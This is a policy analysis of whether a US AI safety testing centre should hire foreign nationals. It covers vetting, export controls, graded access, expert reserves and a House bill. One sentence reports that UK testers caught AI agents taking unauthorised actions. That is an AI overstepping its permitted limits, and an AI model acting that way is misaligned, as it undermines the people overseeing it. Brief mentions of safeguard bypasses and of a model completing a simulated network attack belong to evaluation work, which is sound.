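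The senators' argument also concerns only China. It offers no reason to exclude British or Canadian citizens, as CAISSI does.

#### What vetting can miss

The senators told Wright that vetting is "not a sufficient safeguard" for three reasons. There are more Chinese applicants than the department's counterintelligence office can handle. China hides people's links to the Communist Party, so investigators will probably miss them. Beijing can also force scientists to hand over what they learn, even if it does not employ them.

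The shortage of investigators matters much less at CAISSI, which needs dozens of staff and would have only a few foreign candidates to investigate each year.

Hidden links are a more serious problem. British officials partly address it by requiring years of UK residence before they clear someone, and the same approach could work in the United States. American investigators can check the whole adult life of a Chinese citizen who arrived at 18 and has lived in California for 12 years, but not that of someone who arrived last year. Long residence makes hidden links less likely but cannot rule them out, and a naturalised citizen could have them too.

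No background check can detect pressure that a foreign government has not yet applied. An employer can only limit what an employee can disclose, monitor how they use sensitive systems, and make it easy for them to report a threat. American officials already accept some of this risk when they clear citizens with relatives in hostile countries.

#### Weighing the risk against the expertise

The last premise compares two quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose that *p* is the extra chance each year that a foreign researcher will disclose a secret, compared with the citizen who would otherwise fill the post. *L* is the harm that the disclosure would cause, and *V* is the extra value of the foreign researcher's work that year. Exclusion is worthwhile if

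*p* × *L* > *V*.

If the researcher's work is worth $200,000 a year more than the citizen's and a leak would cost $100 million, excluding the researcher is worthwhile only if the extra risk of a leak exceeds 0.2% a year. If a leak would cost $1 million, the extra risk would have to exceed 20% a year. The cost of a leak, *L*, includes only harm that the post makes possible, so it excludes harm from leaking secrets the researcher already knew from a lab.

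These figures are invented, but they show why one answer is unlikely to suit every post. Someone who builds testing software for public models can do little harm, while someone who reads intelligence on biological weapons can do so much harm that even a very small extra risk might justify excluding them.

### The case for employing foreign nationals

The case for opening CAISSI's posts to foreign nationals also depends on whether they have much of the best expertise, whether enough of them would take the job, and whether evaluations are worse without them.

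There is good evidence that the restrictions shrink the hiring pool. CAISI's rule may exclude from about a third to more than half of the leading AI researchers in the United States.

Foreign researchers might not join CAISI even if the rules allowed it. AISI has persuaded people to leave the labs for much lower pay, including at least one American. But foreign researchers have seen NIST managers shorten foreign guests' agreements, and a post with a one-year trial period is particularly risky for someone on a work visa, because losing the job could also mean losing the right to stay. Several frontier-lab researchers also told the Institute for Law & AI that they would be less likely to join a programme if the Department of Homeland Security ran it, citing its reputation for bureaucracy and their objections to its work. No known survey has asked foreign researchers whether they would join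 CAISI.

Just Security warns that tighter rules could push talent towards China, which recruits through programmes such as Qiming and has approached leading researchers with no Chinese ties. That is a good reason to let foreign nationals work at American companies, but a weaker reason to let them work at CAISI, because a researcher the centre rejects can stay at their lab.

The premise that the restrictions affect evaluations is the hardest to test. AISI, which appoints people of almost any nationality to technical posts, has produced strong work. In April 2026 it found that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete AISI's 32-step simulated network attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In August AISI's testers caught OpenAI and Anthropic agents taking unauthorised actions.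 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart.

AISI has about eight times as much money as CAISI, so its record cannot show how much its hiring policy contributes. CAISI's work is hard to judge because it stopped publishing evaluations in 2026. There is no public example of an American test that failed because the centre lacked a foreign specialist.

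#### Filling a small institute with citizens

Supporters of the current rule can point out that CAISI needs only dozens of people and that far more US citizens than that have worked on frontier models. This is a strong argument for general engineering posts, because a good American engineer can build testing software, and hiring a slightly better foreign one might not justify changing the law.

Members of Congress who want a stronger centre have also focused on other problems. When the House Science Committee considered a bill on the centre in June 2026, members proposed more money and more expert posts, but none of the amendments the committee listed concerned citizenship.

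The objection is weaker for rare specialities, where the few citizens with the right expertise may all prefer to stay at a lab. A citizen with general experience could fill the post but might miss the problem the centre created it to find. This is a clearer argument for an exception for specialists than for opening every vacancy.

Opening unclassified posts to permanent residents who are seeking citizenship would carry less risk than opening them to recent arrivals, and would require fewer legal changes. Congress already allows agencies to pay these residents, many have long records in the United States, and most could become citizens within a few years.

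### Deemed exports and the June 2026 letter

Export law offers an alternative to excluding people from a whole workplace, because it regulates access to particular technology. Under the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a "deemed export". If an engineer in California shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on a work visa, the law treats the design as exported to India, and the employer may need a licence. The regulations normally treat permanent residents like citizens, so showing the design to a Chinese green-card holder would not be a deemed export.

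On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export controls to two AI models, making almost no distinctions among foreign nationals. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it needed a licence to provide Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. The company had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier, according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government 'national security' order*. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported Anthropic's statement that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States". On that description, the order might have covered even permanent residents.

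The order also applied to Anthropic's non-citizen staff, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The government did not publish the letter, but Reuters obtained a copy. According to *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026), Lutnick feared that military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia could exploit the models. Anthropic said the government was worried about reported ways to bypass the models' safeguards, and that these weaknesses were minor and also found in other models.

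Commerce probably relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence, and the department often does this for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These letters usually concern particular customers, and one covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

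Commerce withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said in a notice quoted by Willison (2026) that it would begin restoring access the next day. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile and said it undercut global safety and governance. The withdrawal covered only these two models, so Commerce could send a similar letter about another model.

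The episode shows a practical problem with sorting people only by nationality. Anthropic's foreign employees could not use the models even to investigate the weaknesses that had alarmed the government. Those who had spent years making models safer lost access along with customers Anthropic had never met.

### Vetting graded by access

Companies that handle controlled technology usually manage foreign staff through a technology control plan, which is a set of written rules on who may use the technology and under what conditions. Commerce Department guidance lists the main elements: management commitment, physical and information security, personnel screening, training and regular self-evaluation.

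Just Security proposes adapting these plans for AI labs. Most companies can protect a controlled document by recording who opens it, but an AI model can generate controlled information that no one has stored in a file. The labs would therefore record employees' prompts to internal models and the models' outputs. They would also vet each employee according to the harm that person's access could cause.

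The table sets out the proposed levels. The last column extends them to government testing, which the original proposal does not cover.

| Access | Vetting proposed for lab staff | Comparable work at an institute |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary systems, with no controlled information | Immigration status and checks against government lists | Building general testing tools, studying public models |
| Unreleased models, or weapons-related and cyber evaluations | Review of contacts with countries of concern | Testing models before release |
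| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | More rigorous review, with a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting for the most sensitive roles | Running the secure systems that hold unreleased models |

The middle level draws on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the export rules for military technology. For certain transfers, nationality alone does not disqualify an employee under these rules. A company can instead screen employees for "substantive contacts", such as regular travel to a country of concern, continuing contact with its agents, or business ties there. This would suit the London researcher, whose nationality is the only thing against them under CAISSI's rule. At the top level, labs could adapt the guidelines officials use for security clearances.

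#### Licences for Chinese nationals

Graded vetting would help some nationalities much more than others. The EAR let companies release certain technology to nationals of partner countries without a licence, but have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. A lab has to apply for a licence for each Chinese national separately, submit a CV and keep the employee away from the controlled work until Commerce decides. For military technology under ITAR, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. Just Security therefore expects labs to keep some of these employees out of weapons-related tests.

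An institute that followed the export-control rules in ITAR and the EAR could not use a newly arrived Chinese researcher for some of its most important work. But both normally treat permanent residents like citizens. A lab can therefore share unclassified military technology with a Chinese green-card holder without a licence, while CAISI will not employ the same person to study a public model.

#### Help from the government

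About a week before the Anthropic letter, President Trump took a more selective approach. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to protect their most advanced AI. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting".

This help could solve a problem for labs in California. State law requires an employer that commissions certain background reports from an outside firm to tell the employee what the inquiry covers, get written consent and offer a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, an organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence, because candidates should not see a counterintelligence assessment.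 If the government did the checking, it could keep the sensitive material and give the lab only a recommendation on access.

That would protect intelligence sources, but an employee who lost access might never learn why or be able to correct a mistake. President Trump did not create a right of appeal in the memorandum. He also left companies free to refuse the help, and did not say whether an agency could reuse the results when a vetted researcher applied for a government job.

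#### Separating colleagues on a small team

Graded access is easier to enforce in a large company than in a small institute, because a lab can move an employee to another project. On a CAISSI team of perhaps eight people, someone excluded from one evaluation may sit beside the people running it and be the only expert on a tool they need. Colleagues may accidentally reveal results to that person or stop asking them for useful advice.

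Grading access also relies on some of the vetting that the senators distrust, though it partly addresses their concern by reducing the damage if vetting fails. Someone with a well-hidden link to a foreign government could still join, but would at first see little that the government wanted to protect. For a body whose work ranges from public benchmarks to classified cyber tests, graded access fits the risk better than a single citizenship rule.

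### Foreign institutes that test American models

The June letter also affected access for governments abroad. It covered citizens of allied countries, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026), and required a licence for every destination. Anthropic would therefore have needed a licence to let AISI test either model in London. Employing an American tester there would not have removed that requirement, because the model would still have been going abroad.

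AISI then lost early access to another model, although no known export ban prevented Anthropic from sharing it. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September 2026 without first giving it to AISI. Anthropic did give similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. The company did not explain its decision, and British officials feared that American labs were becoming protectionist.

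Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, called the report "just the start of what is to come" and said that a British strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years would be "unserious". That prediction goes beyond the evidence, because only days earlier, as TNW notes, OpenAI had given AISI its GPT-6 Astra model to test before release. One withheld model may reflect one company's decision, but it shows that AISI can lose access to models even when the law permits that access.

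Access to models may become a greater constraint on AISI than recruitment. The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate guaranteed access with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. An agreement between Britain and the United States could name AISI as an approved recipient, so that future controls on access would not interrupt its tests.

The United States might ask for something in return, such as limits on which AISI staff could use the models. US export rules can also apply when a foreign organisation releases controlled technology to an employee from a third country. AISI might therefore have to keep Chinese or Indian staff out of some tests, even though British rules allowed it to hire them.

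### A reserve of cleared experts

Governments can also prepare to borrow experts in an emergency. The Institute for Law & AI proposed a National AI Reserve Corps in November 2025. The government would clear researchers in advance while they kept their jobs at labs, universities and non-profits. They would train together, perhaps twice a year, and officials could call on them for up to 130 days a year. During a crisis the government would pay them at ordinary federal rates, and their employers could make up the difference.

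In June 2026, President Trump adopted a similar idea in NSPM-11, which gave the Office of Personnel Management 120 days to begin setting up an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. Americans for Responsible Innovation sees this as an implicit admission that the government cannot permanently hire all the AI talent it would need in a crisis. The memorandum contains no membership rules and does not mention the Commerce Department or CAISSI, then called CAISI, so CAISSI might have to ask other agencies for the reserve's help.

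The proposal deals well with delay. A seven-month clearance process would finish too late to help in a three-week crisis, but an agency can complete it beforehand. Since a first Top Secret clearance costs more than $5,000, clearing 200 people would cost at least $1 million, plus later checks and training. That would be a tenth of CAISI's 2026 budget but a small sum for the Pentagon.

During the Cold War, the government recruited executives, mostly from industry, for a National Defense Executive Reserve that it could activate in an emergency, but it never did. A 1983 report found low membership, inconsistent recruitment and training, and very little money. The reserve lost its funding after the Cold War. A new reserve could also become a list of names unless an agency has the staff and money to run regular exercises.

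The reserve could also take the labs' best people when the labs most need them, especially if one of the labs' own models had caused the emergency. Those employees would have conflicts of interest when investigating their employer or its competitors. The reserve would also do little for foreign nationals, because normal clearance rules exclude them and the institute expressly left non-citizens out of its study.

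### Faster clearances

The Institute for Law & AI wants a way to move AI specialists to the front of the clearance queue in an emergency. Agencies could run suitability and clearance checks at the same time, accept each other's decisions and use interim clearances more often. One expert told the institute that the Pentagon had recently moved towards issuing interim clearances within days or weeks.

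A fast track for security clearances would help CAISI hire citizens from AI labs for its cyber team, which now accepts only people who already hold a clearance. But other applicants would wait longer unless Congress also paid for more investigators and adjudicators.

The institute also recommends consistent rules on past drug use, with shorter periods of abstinence or formal waivers for people whose skills an agency badly needs. Current users would remain ineligible. Agencies often reject people who have used illegal drugs in the past year. Clear rules could encourage applications from people who assume that an honest answer would disqualify them.

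None of these changes would let a foreign national hold an ordinary clearance. They would help the Iranian-born American only if delay were the main obstacle, because adjudicators would still have to decide whether that researcher's family created too great a risk.

### Letting labs lend their staff

Another of the institute's proposals might help foreign nationals more, although that was not its purpose. The institute suggests that Congress let for-profit companies lend AI experts under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, or create a separate exchange. The Pentagon has had authority to run exchanges with private companies since the 2017 defence act.

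If Congress extended the Act on its present terms, Anthropic or OpenAI could perhaps lend NIST an H-1B holder on detail for unclassified work. Such a detail would normally avoid both the citizenship rules for appointments and the pay restriction.

The obvious danger is that a borrowed researcher might favour the employer they would return to. The Institute for Law & AI suggests shorter assignments, reports to Congress and a ban on making policy. CAISI would need stricter limits, because even staff doing only technical work could see a competitor's unreleased model. It could have borrowed researchers work only on shared methods and public models, where they would still be useful.

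### H.R. 9363 and the 15 expert posts

The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would give the centre a basis in law for five years and a new way to hire. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced it on 18 June 2026 with one Democratic and three Republican co-sponsors (U.S. Congress, *AI Security and Innovation Act*, 2026). The bill is not law, and its latest known step was the House Science Committee's approval later that month, by 29 votes to 0.

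The bill would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, compared with up to $10 million in 2026, according to Roll Call (2026). Congress would still have to provide the money in separate acts. Obernolte proposed and then withdrew two amendments, one to raise the figure to $100 million and another to let the centre hire as many technical experts as it needed.

The House Science Committee adopted the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which would let the Commerce Secretary appoint up to 15 experts regardless of other laws on the "appointment, number, classification, or compensation of employees". The Secretary could pay each of them up to the Vice President's salary. That is still far below what the labs pay, but 15 experts would be a large addition to a centre of this size.

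#### Whether it would lift the citizenship bar

The bill does not mention the citizenship of the experts. Its effect would depend on how its general wording applied to each restriction.

The bill would probably free the 15 posts from President Ford's executive order. Congress can override an executive order, and this one covers appointments to the competitive service, whose hiring rules the bill sets aside. NIST could then lawfully appoint a Chinese researcher with a green card without showing that no qualified citizen was available. The current pay restriction would not be an obstacle either if the researcher were seeking citizenship.

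The H-1B holder and the London researcher would have a weaker case. NIST's lawyers could argue that the pay restriction is a law on the "compensation of employees" and that the bill overrides it. But Congress wrote the restriction as a limit on spending and renews it every year, so a later appropriations act might prevail over the bill. Congress expressly exempted the Department of Defense from such bans in the 1990s, and a cautious agency would probably not pay either researcher without an equally explicit exemption.

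Congress could settle the question by adding a sentence to the bill. It could exempt all 15 experts from the pay restriction, or only those from allied countries, whom it used to exempt across the government. The second option would allow the London researcher to be hired at little political risk, but would probably exclude many of the Indian and Chinese nationals who work at American labs.

Even an express exemption would not require CAISSI to change its own rule. The bill would allow the Secretary to appoint experts, but the Secretary could still choose only citizens. The bill also would not change the clearance rules, so most foreign experts would work only on unclassified tests.

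#### Exchanges with foreign institutes

The bill would also let the centre's director take part in "talent exchanges" with similar institutes abroad, except those in countries it defines as foreign adversaries. An AISI employee could spend several months at the American centre while staying on the British payroll. This would avoid the pay restriction and, if the visitor did not receive a federal appointment, the citizenship rules for employees.

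For the London researcher, joining AISI first could therefore become the easiest way to work at the American centre. The exception for adversaries depends on where the foreign institute is, not the visitor's nationality, so AISI could in principle send an Indian or Chinese employee. American officials could still refuse a visa or restrict what the visitor could see.

The Commerce Secretary would also have to report to Congress every year on "any talent or personnel gaps" that affected the centre's work. The bill does not require figures on citizenship, but the Secretary could report which specialist posts the centre had failed to fill and how many qualified applicants its citizenship rule had excluded.
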